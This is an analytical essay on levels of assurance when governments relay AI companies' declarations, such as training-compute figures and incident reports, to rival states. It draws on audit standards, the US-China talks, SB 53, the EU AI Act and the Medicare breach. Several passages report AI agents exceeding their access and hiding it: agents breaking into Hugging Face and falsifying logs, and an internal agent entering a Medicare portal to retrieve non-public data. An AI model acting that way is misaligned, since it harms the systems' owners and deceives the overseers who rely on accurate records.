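# How far a government can vouch for what AI companies declare: levels of assurance in transparency between states

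## What a declaration is and what assurance adds to it

Transparency between states about artificial intelligence means that one government tells another what its AI companies are building, how their systems performed in tests and what has gone wrong with them. The idea comes from arms control, where rivals exchange figures about their weapons so that neither has to assume the worst. A government knows how many missiles it has because it owns them, but it does not own the data centres in which private firms train AI models, and it mostly learns what happens there from the firms.

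A *declaration* is a statement of fact by an AI company to its government, which the government may then send to another state. Each checkable item in it is a *declared figure*. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company declares two things:

- (a) its largest training run from January to June used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP;
- (b) it made no other run above 10^26 FLOP.

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. A model's *training compute* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. These operations are the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform.

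The company has to calculate the number in (a), because no meter displays it. An engineer multiplies the number of chips by the operations each could perform per second at full speed, the share of full speed they reached in practice and the number of seconds they ran. With 50,000 chips, 10^15 operations per second, a share of 40 per cent and 8 million seconds (about 93 days), the product is 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A compliance office puts the result on a form and an executive signs it. The ministry that receives the form may file it, query it or send inspectors. If the government has agreed to share the figure, diplomats copy it into a note for the *receiving state*, the rival government that must decide whether to rely on it.

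The rival's officials see the figure 1.6 × 10^26 under a national letterhead, but they cannot tell whether anyone in the sending government checked it against the chip records or a clerk just copied it. They therefore have no basis for *assurance*, which is justified confidence in a statement because someone other than its maker examined evidence for it.

### Who checks, and for whom

Auditors have thought about the value of an outsider's check for much longer than anyone in AI policy. Their general international standard for checks on anything other than past financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for accountants worldwide. Its three most important parties are the *responsible party*, who answers for the thing described; the *practitioner*, who gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion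 about the description; and the *intended users*, who the practitioner expects will use that conclusion. The work counts as assurance only if the practitioner aims to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party, so it is sensible for a company to recheck its own arithmetic for its own peace of mind, but that isn't assurance.

In the invented case, the company is the responsible party because it ran the training. It is also what IAASB calls the measurer, because it worked out the figure. The receiving state is an intended user, even if the checker addressed the report to a ministry at home, because IAASB allows for users beyond the addressee. The practitioner could be an audit firm, a public institute that tests AI models, or a team of inspectors from several countries. IAASB allows non-accountants to do the work if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least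 as demanding as those for accountants.

The government's role is harder to define because it may have several at once. It is a relay when it forwards the form, and the practitioner when its officials examine the records and report a conclusion. It is also an interested party throughout, since it wants something from the exchange, perhaps the rival's restraint or a good reputation for its own industry. If it adopts the company's figures as a national statement, it comes close to being a responsible party itself, and a rival may then think the government is checking its own statement.

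The IAASB tells practitioners to decline an engagement if they have reason to believe they will not meet the independence requirements. A ministry can hardly decline when it is the only body with legal power to demand the records. Its interest in the outcome is not always a defect, because a regulator that wants to catch firms that under-report has every reason to be suspicious of the company. But the same regulator represents its own side in dealings with a rival state, so its checks may be demanding enough for its own purposes and still give the rival only weak evidence.

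### Criteria, misstatement and materiality

Anyone who wants to check the figure of 1.6 × 10^26 must know what the company counted. IAASB distinguishes the thing being measured (here the training run) from the resulting information (the figure), and calls the benchmarks used to measure it *criteria*. For training compute, the criteria are counting rules. They must settle, for example, whether to count the operations from a week of training that had to be repeated after a crash. They must also settle whether the run includes the refinement that developers usually do after the main training, for instance by rewarding good answers. If the company in the example spent another 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP on refinement, it could honestly declare either 1.6 × 10^26 or 2.0 × 10^26, depending on the rule. A rival that assumed the wrong rule would be off by a fifth or a quarter.

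According to the IAASB, suitable criteria are relevant, complete (they leave out nothing that matters), reliable, neutral and understandable. They must also be available to the intended users. In diplomacy, this last condition could easily go unmet, because a company and its ministry may work from ten pages of counting rules while the rival state receives one number.

A *misstatement* is the difference between the declared figure and the figure that properly applying the criteria would give. Under IAASB's definition, a misstatement may be deliberate or accidental, may concern a quantity or a description, and may be an omission. Accidental misstatements deserve more attention in AI declarations than they get in ordinary accounts. VOA, the broadcaster funded by the US government, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform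 for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. A company whose systems have altered its records can declare something false in good faith, and a checker who looks only for dishonest managers will miss it.

Many misstatements are not *material*, meaning large enough to change what the reader would decide. IAASB requires practitioners to consider materiality both when they plan their work and when they evaluate the result. Suppose the true figure for (a) is 1.7 × 10^26. The error doesn't affect a rival that only wants to know if the company has passed 10^26. A rival tracking how fast the company's training runs grow might care about six per cent, though probably not much. If the true figure is 3.2 × 10^26, the second rival has a badly wrong picture of that growth, but the first is still right that the company has passed 10^26.

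A checker therefore needs to know what question the reader wants the declaration to answer before deciding how thoroughly to check it. This is rarely a problem in commerce, because investors are happy to explain what they care about. It is awkward between rival states, because a state that tells the other side which errors would matter also reveals something about its own plans.

### Correctness and completeness

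Claims (a) and (b) need different evidence. Claim (a) raises a question of *correctness*, meaning whether what the company declared is true. The run took place, the company has identified it, and a checker can name the places where it left traces, such as the chip logs, the electricity bills and the files that the engineers saved during the run. The checker starts from the declared figure and works back to that evidence.

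Claim (b) concerns *completeness*, meaning whether the company declared everything it should have. The checker has no declared figure to start from. A company with 100,000 more of the same chips could have made a second run of equal size during the same 93 days, and the records of the declared run could be entirely accurate without showing it. To support (b), a checker has to account for all the computing available to the company, including rented machines, and show that none of it went into another run above the line. In the IAASB's terms, a hidden run is an omission, which counts as a misstatement. In practice, a dishonest company would choose this kind of misstatement because it leaves every declared figure correct.

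There is some overlap between (a) and (b). The word "largest" makes (a) partly a claim about completeness, since a hidden run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would make it false. It is simplest to read (a) as a statement about only the run the company has identified, and to leave hidden runs to (b).

Counting rules also matter more for (b), because a loose rule can turn a breach into compliance, whereas for (a) it shifts the answer by some percentage. A second model might use 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in main training and 0.2 × 10^26 in refinement. If the rules count the two stages as one run, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and (b) is false, but if they count them as separate runs, (b) is true.

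### What states might exchange

Training compute is one of several figures that states could exchange, and it is among the easier ones to check. The table lists five kinds of figure and separates the part of each that can be measured from the part that requires judgment.

| Kind of figure | What a checker can measure | What a checker must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations, from chips, speed and running time | Which stages and repeated attempts belong to one run |
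| Data-centre capacity | Electrical power in megawatts; number of installed chips | Whose capacity it is when one firm builds and another rents |
| Test results | The score of a given model under a fixed set-up | Whether the test captures the danger in question, and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out |
| Safeguards | Whether a control exists and is switched on; how many trial attacks it stopped | Whether the control is good enough |
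| Incidents | When an event happened and which systems it touched | Whether the event counts as an incident, how serious it was and what caused it |

Checking the items lower in the table takes more judgement. An engineer can settle a dispute about megawatts by taking a measurement, but a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate may never be settled. The most a checker can do in that case is apply a standard that both sides agreed on beforehand.

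A government can also get test results without a declaration from the company. If a public institute runs the tests itself, IAASB calls the work a direct engagement, because the practitioner does the measuring. If the company runs the tests and a practitioner then examines the result, the work is an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the institute does not have to rely on the company's calculations, but it still depends on the company to hand over the right model.

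Whether a government's declaration about incidents is accurate can depend on what counts as an incident. VOA asked several specialists what a US-Chinese alert system might cover. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. The break-in at Hugging Face meets Triolo's description but may well fall short of Chan's. A government that reported no incidents for that month could therefore be telling the truth by Chan's criterion while concealing a major event by Triolo's.

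### The US-China talks, May to November 2026

The United States and China are the obvious pair for such an exchange, and they have begun to talk. In May 2026, after Donald Trump's state visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. The outcome included a proposal that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

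Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI. One was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI), with a meeting due by November, and the other was a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. InfoCom (2026), in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, added that the channel is separate from the dialogue and had no starting date. China's own summary was more general. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, found in it only that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent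 the misuse and abuse of AI.

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both remarks. But a description of how laboratories test their models contains no results for any particular model, so it gives a checker no declared figure to verify.

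The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Beijing's readout called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the incident channel more cautiously than Bessent had. It reports that the governments have "agreed in principle to explore" a mechanism, whose scope and operation remain unclear. Until someone publishes rules for the channel, the cautious wording is the safer guide. Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have safeguards, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that would mean, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Without definitions, an auditor would have a subject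 matter but no criteria for assessing it.

A related understanding on military AI is no firmer. On 20 November, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

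On these accounts, neither government has publicly promised to share figures for training compute, data-centre capacity or individual test results, or said anything in public about checking what its companies supply. Private understandings may go further, and the incident channel, if it opens, would carry at least some information that comes from companies. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. That order is right, because a government can only pass on reports it has received. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Those staff would be well placed to check the reports they handle, if their governments asked them to.

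### Four levels

Before sending claims (a) and (b) to a rival, a government can handle them in one of four ways. In *pass-through reporting*, it relays the company's statement without checking the content. In *documentary review*, its officials read the company's records and check them for consistency, but do not say whether the statement is true. In *limited assurance*, a checker does restricted work and reports whether it found anything that suggests a material misstatement. In *independently verified attestation*, a body independent of the company reaches a positive conclusion based largely on evidence that the company does not control.

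The last name, "independently verified attestation", could mislead readers who know the audit standard. IAASB uses "attestation" only to indicate who did the measuring, and an attestation engagement can yield either limited assurance or *reasonable assurance*, a positive opinion with a low but not zero risk of error. Independently verified attestation is at the top of the scale because of its independence, positive conclusion and outside evidence. Pass-through reporting and documentary review would not qualify as assurance under IAASB's definition, because nobody expresses a conclusion. The scale still includes them because a figure that officials merely forwarded can arrive under the same letterhead as one that inspectors spent months verifying.

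## Pass-through reporting: the government relays what it was told

A government that forwards a company's declaration without checking it can still confirm who made the statement, when they made it, and that nobody altered it on the way. In the invented case, an honest covering note might read: "On 14 July the company told this ministry that its largest training run from January to June used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. We enclose its statement and have not examined the content." The note would be true even if the company had made the number up.

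Even a government that only relays what a company declared can introduce errors, because ministries translate, round and summarise, and each step can change the meaning. If a company declares its largest *completed* run and a clerk omits "completed", the receiving state may wrongly conclude that no larger run is under way. The ministry can easily guard against this by sending the original document along with its translation. If the company also signs the file digitally, the receiving state can confirm for itself that no one has altered it.

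### The accountant who gives no assurance

Accountants call work of this kind a *compilation engagement*. The accountant arranges a client's figures in the proper form and gives no assurance about them. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised)*, the accountant does not have to verify that the client's information is accurate or complete, and the report must not express an opinion or conclusion "in any form". The standard is mainly for financial accounts, but accountants may adapt it to greenhouse gas statements and statistical returns, so a return of FLOP figures would fit too.

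According to IFAC, one reason to apply a standard even when an accountant gives no assurance is that outsiders who see the accountant's name beside the figures may misunderstand how far the accountant was involved. The accountant must therefore state in the report that the client supplied the information and that the accountant was not required to verify it. A ministry could put the same disclaimer on company declarations it relays under its letterhead.

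An accountant who compiles figures must still understand the client's business and records, read the finished figures with that knowledge, and ask for corrections if something looks incomplete or wrong. If the figures need changing to avoid a material misstatement and the client refuses, the accountant must withdraw. A ministry that only relays declarations may do none of this. Suppose an engineer mistypes the exponent in claim (a) and declares 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. One of the company's 50,000 chips would finish that computation in 40 seconds, so anyone who knew the industry would question the figure, but a clerk who didn't could send it abroad.

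The duty to withdraw raises a harder problem for governments. A ministry might forward a figure that its own intelligence service believes is false. "We have not examined the content" would then be accurate about the ministry's own staff but thoroughly misleading. An accountant in that position has to withdraw, but explains why only to the client, so outside readers may never learn the reasons. A government could adopt the same rule by promising not to forward any statement it believes is false. The rival government would have to take the promise on trust, but breaking it would be a lie by the government itself, which is more serious between states than passing on someone else's lie.

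### What gives an unchecked statement weight

Companies often tell the truth because lying is risky, and a receiving state can take that into account. Put crudely, a false figure pays only if

G > p × C,

where G is what the company gains from the falsehood, p is the chance that someone exposes it, and C is what exposure would cost. A ministry that only relays adds almost nothing to p, since it isn't looking. Other things have to do that work. Publication raises p, because competitors, journalists and former employees can compare the statement with what they know. Penalties raise C, and so does a named signatory, who cannot easily spread the blame across the company.

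California put several of these pressures into law in September 2025, when it enacted SB 53. The act sets reporting duties for developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes both the original run and later refinement, so the invented company's declared run would count as 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP and its second model as 1.1 × 10^26.

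Yet the company would not have to report either number. The law uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to declare it. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report covering matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

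Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since three of its four categories require that harm has already occurred. Two require death or bodily injury, and the third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

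The penalty for a false statement is low. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and a large developer that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, which would hardly matter to a company with much to gain. Damage to its reputation could cost far more, but is harder to count on. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is fair to a company that miscounts honestly, but it does not protect the receiving state from such mistakes. It is also far from clear that a false FLOP figure would count as a statement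 about catastrophic risk.

The reports that accompany a model's release are public, but those on incidents and internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an annual summary without company names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Outsiders will therefore have little to check against what they know. Employees are better placed to expose errors. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes protections for staff who take certain concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and a duty on large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An earlier draft would also have required a yearly report from an independent auditor from 2030, which would have given someone the job of looking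 for errors, but legislators removed that requirement.

SB 53 also allows California to forward incident reports to the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services must "review" each report from a developer, but the act does not require it to establish whether the report is true. If Washington then shared a report with a rival government, the rival might easily think that both California and Washington had checked the company's account.

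### Biological weapons returns

States have relied on unchecked declarations for decades under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The treaty has no verification regime, so its members agreed to exchange information through *confidence-building measures*. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small secretariat, has records of these returns going back to 1987. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they cover subjects including disease outbreaks, laboratories of the highest biosafety level, biological defence research and vaccine plants. A government knows much of this first-hand, which gives it an advantage over a ministry that has to ask an AI company.

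The record is still poor. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, list low participation, doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many returns. Outsiders can open a return on the BWC Implementation Support Unit's website, *CBM Report Submissions*, only if the state that filed it has consented. The lack of analysis and restricted access make the other problems worse, because a false entry is fairly unlikely to be caught when few people can read a return and hardly anyone analyses it.

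The Soviet Union provided the worst example. It took part in the exchange in the late 1980s without declaring its large secret weapons programme. The programme came to light through a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and a change of government, after which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Other states could not have found it by reading the returns more carefully.

China's foreign ministry points out that China has submitted a return every year since 1989. That is evidence of diligence, and it would distinguish China from states that rarely file, but any country could file every year and still make errors in every return.

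The questions also haven't kept up with the science. According to a speaker at a United Nations meeting on the treaty in August 2025, states last changed the forms in 2011, when they made minor revisions and deleted one form. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that confidence-building and transparency were still on the agenda in Geneva in August 2026. The same kind of delay would harm AI declarations much sooner. For instance, a form that covered only the main training run would miss more and more as companies moved their computing into refinement.

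### The OECD's reporting framework

The closest thing to an international system of AI declarations is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs at the request of the G7 group of rich democracies. Organisations volunteer to describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems, measured against a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The reports go to the OECD rather than a government, but the OECD handles them much as a ministry would if it were relaying companies' declarations.

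The OECD is also unusually open about how little it checks. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the reporting organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. They "will not assess or verify the substance" of what it wrote. The reporting organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes the submission in full. The OECD warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

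The OECD may remove an organisation that supplied inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But since the staff don't test the substance, someone else would normally have to discover the discrepancy first. This is easier than for many biological weapons returns because the reports are published in full. Delisting is a mild punishment, and a company could avoid it by never volunteering to report.

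The framework began in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026 with simpler forms meant to attract smaller firms. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as RATP, the Paris transport operator, and a preparatory school. Google, Anthropic, Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on it. Organisations that pledge still have to submit a report, and the deadline for the next analytical review was 1 September 2026.

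A rival state would learn little from this mix of participants, though wider participation is welcome. It would be told how a transport company manages risk and perhaps nothing about several of the laboratories it worries about. The framework also mainly covers practices, so even a full set of honest reports would not include the figure in claim (a).

### The Medicare portal

In all these systems, somebody sends a report. But the Australian government heard nothing for almost three months after an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal in June 2026. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from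 another health agency, the agent turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Australia could have relayed to another state |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Nothing |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | Nothing |
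| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | The company's account, if anyone had opened the email |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email | The company's account |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | The company's account and one finding of its own |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | The same, now in the hands of people who deal with other governments |

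The first gap, of 54 days, arose because OpenAI did not notice the incident until it looked back over what it described as billions of agent runs. The second gap, of 29 days, arose because the company chose to wait or was slow to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that there was no notification until 10 September and promised to investigate why the government's own systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government was responsible for the last gap, of nine days.

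If Australia had owed another state a list of AI incidents at the end of July, it would have left this one out in good faith. An incident channel like the one the United States and China are discussing would have the same weakness. A reporting law helps with only part of the delay. If the 15-day limit in California's SB 53 had applied, it would have run from discovery, so a report would have been due by about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the break-in probably fell outside the law's definition, since no one seems to have been physically hurt, and any report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

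Australia had no such duty. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify, and both said they would welcome a legal requirement, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes a regulator with power to enforce penalties, a duty on developers to disclose rogue behaviour rapidly, and independent evaluation of their models. The duty to disclose would give the government more information to relay, and independent evaluation could let it do more than relay what companies say.

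The public statements after the breach also show how a company's account can merge with a government's. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Two weeks later, Albanese announced that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (quoted in SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Australian staff had done some investigating of their own by then, so he may have been relying on more than the email. Listeners can't tell from his statement, because it doesn't include who held the belief or on what evidence.

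### Claims (a) and (b) at this level

Under pass-through reporting, the government should relay claim (a) to the rival as "the company states that its largest run used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP". The government does not check the figure, so it would not catch a lie, a miscount or a wrong exponent. The rival can judge the figure only by what the company would lose if the truth came out, and how likely that is. For a well-known model this may be mildly reassuring, since dozens of engineers know roughly how much computing it took and some of them will take that knowledge to other jobs.

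Publishing claim (b) helps less, because outsiders who might recognise a wrong figure for a famous model have no reason to look for a model that nobody has announced. The Soviet returns failed because of what they left out. An employee who worked on the hidden run could reveal it, but a company hiding a run would presumably choose a small and loyal team.

The ministry can deal with a second kind of omission itself. Suppose it wrote to five companies and four replied. If it forwards the four statements without comment, the rival state may assume they cover the whole national industry. The ministry knows which companies it asked and which did not answer, so it can vouch for a list of both without inspecting any company records.

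## Documentary review: officials check the records but give no conclusion

In documentary review, officials compare the training log, which a ministry that only relays claim (a) never sees, with the declared figure and the company's other records. They would therefore catch a mistyped exponent.

After checking the records, the officials do not say whether the company's figure is true. Their covering note might read: "We compared the company's figure with its training log and its chip invoices. We attach the results and express no opinion on whether the figure is correct." They give no conclusion because doing so would also vouch that they had done enough work to support it, and a small office may carry out five checks competently without knowing whether five are enough.

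### Agreed-upon procedures

Accountants sell a service on these terms, called an *agreed-upon procedures engagement*. The client and the accountant agree on a list of steps. The accountant then carries them out and reports the findings from each, and readers draw their own conclusions. The rules are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), which also covers non-financial subjects, such as passenger numbers reported to a civil aviation authority.

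A finding must be a fact that another accountant would also reach by performing the same step. For example, an accountant could report that the invoices list 50,000 chips, but not that the company keeps reliable records. The IAASB therefore suggests verbs such as "compare", "trace", "inquire" and "recalculate", and warns that "certify", "verify" and "review" may mislead. Auditors use "review" for a kind of limited assurance, while "documentary review" uses the word only in its everyday sense. A ministry writing to a rival would therefore be clearer if it said that its officials read and compared the records.

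For the invented company, the officials' findings might look like this:

| Step | Finding | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the chip invoices with the training log | Both give 50,000 chips | Whether the company had other chips |
| Trace the start and end of the run in the scheduling log | The run lasted 90 days | Whether anyone edited the log |
| Recalculate the operations from chips, speed, utilisation and time | 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP | Where the company got its utilisation figure |
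| Recalculate the operations from the size of the model and its training data | 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP | Whether the size and data records describe this model |
| Inquire whether the company made any other run above 10^26 FLOP | An executive said no | Whether to believe the executive |

All five findings can be accurate even if the executive lied, because the last one reports only what the executive said.

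The choice of steps is the weak point of the arrangement. The client must acknowledge that the steps suit the purpose. The accountant's report says that the accountant takes no position on this and that further steps might have revealed other matters. A client could therefore choose steps that avoid the problem. The IAASB forbids accountants to accept the work if they know that the steps are inappropriate, and mentions steps chosen to bias readers as a warning sign. However, the accountants' international code of ethics does not require independence for this kind of engagement; the report must only state whether any independence rule applied. A ministry with an interest in the outcome could do this work even if independence rules would bar it from giving assurance.

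The standard also lets readers other than the client agree on the steps. A rival state could help write the list of steps, which would remove much of the suspicion about how the ministry chose them.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Readers need to see the findings to draw their own conclusions, but a model's size and the amount of its training data are among a company's most valuable secrets. A ministry would probably send a rival government only a summary, such as "our two calculations agreed". The IAASB permits a summary only alongside the full findings, with a warning that it does not replace them. A government that receives only the summary can't redo the calculations, so it has to trust the ministry's competence as well as the company's records.

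### Two calculations of the same run

The company's engineer calculated the figure from the chips, with a round 8 million seconds for the running time. The scheduling log, which records the jobs on each chip, gives 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. With that correction and the same utilisation (the share of full speed that the chips reached), the officials get

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

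They can also ignore the chips and start from the model. A language model consists of *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. If the model has 10^12 parameters and the company trained it on 2.6 × 10^13 tokens, the total is

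6 × 10^12 × 2.6 × 10^13 = 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

Both results round to the declared 1.6 × 10^26. Their agreement is some evidence for that figure because the inputs come from different parts of the company. Data centre staff log the chips, and researchers record the tokens.

A disagreement between the two calculations can also point to its cause. If the run crashed and the company repeated a week of it, the chips did that week's work twice, but the researchers may have counted its tokens only once. The chip calculation would then be about eight per cent higher than the token calculation. If the token calculation is several times higher, the model may be a common type that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and someone may have mistakenly put the total number of parameters into the formula.

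The 40 per cent utilisation figure needs more care than the other inputs. Engineers often work out utilisation backwards, by dividing the result of the token calculation by the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. Here, 1.56 × 10^26 divided by 3.9 × 10^26 gives 40 per cent. If the company got its figure this way, the chip calculation just reproduces the token calculation's result, and the two would agree even if the token count were wrong. The officials should ask for a utilisation figure that comes from the chips' own activity counters. If the company has none, they can still report that 50,000 such chips could not have performed more than 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, even at full speed.

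All of this supports claim (a) only if the records are real. The officials are reading copies that the company chose and handed over.

### The other 91 days

The declared run took 90 of the 181 days from January to June in an ordinary year. The same chips could have completed a second run of equal size in the remaining 91 days, without the company buying or renting more machines. Of the five findings in the table, only the executive's answer is relevant to claim (b).

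More records could narrow the gap, even without accounting for every hour. At the same speed and utilisation, the chips need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, so if the records account for more than 33 of the 91 days, too little time is left for another run above the line. The refinement of the declared model, at 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP, would account for about 23 days if it ran on these chips, and the officials would need to account for roughly ten more. If the company could reach 50 per cent utilisation, however, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 46 days, and the records would have to account for 45.

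To do this properly, the officials would need:

- a register of all the chips that the company owned or rented, with the invoices, leases and cloud contracts behind it;
- scheduling logs for all of those chips over the full 181 days, including idle time;
- evidence of what each large block of time was for, such as customers' bills for the hours that the chips spent answering their questions;
- records of which saved model each training job started from.

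The last item guards against a company splitting one long run into several jobs, each below 10^26 FLOP. The counting rules should also specify how to declare a run that starts in May and ends in August, which could otherwise be left out of both half-yearly declarations.

Even complete logs cover only the machines in the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks, accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden ones. The records listed above serve the first task. The company's register is a poor starting point for the second, because a dishonest company would leave the hidden site out. Officials could compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and the accounts of cloud and power companies,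 which come from someone else. Beyond that, they would need physical evidence, such as measurements at the site.

### How the European Union collects the figure

The European Union asks companies how much compute they used to train a model, which California's SB 53 does not. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate this figure. They do not bind companies, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

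The guidelines give both of the calculations above. A developer may use either of them or another method, and the Commission does not ask for a second calculation. As an illustration, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight small models, six from parameters and tokens and two from chip time, assuming 50 per cent utilisation for those two. It did not calculate any of the eight both ways. If a developer files a single calculation, officials have nothing to compare it with unless they ask for more.

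Developers should generally count all the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes refinement, so the invented company would notify 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It also includes generating artificial training data that the company keeps private. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count all 100. It may leave out tests of the model and experiments that only taught the staff something. It may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model that the new one learned to imitate, so a very capable model can have a modest figure. Because companies can legitimately do so much computing outside the count, the notified figures could never add up to all the computing their chips did, and so could not settle claim (b).

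The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30 per cent. For a reported 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the true value could lie anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^26. This range is wide enough to hide a forgotten refinement stage, although a company that left the stage out on purpose could hardly call the result its best judgement. Near the threshold, an error within the margin can mean that the Commission is never notified of a model. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP need not notify, even though the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission asks such developers to keep monitoring their usage, but it receives no notification that would prompt it to question the estimate.

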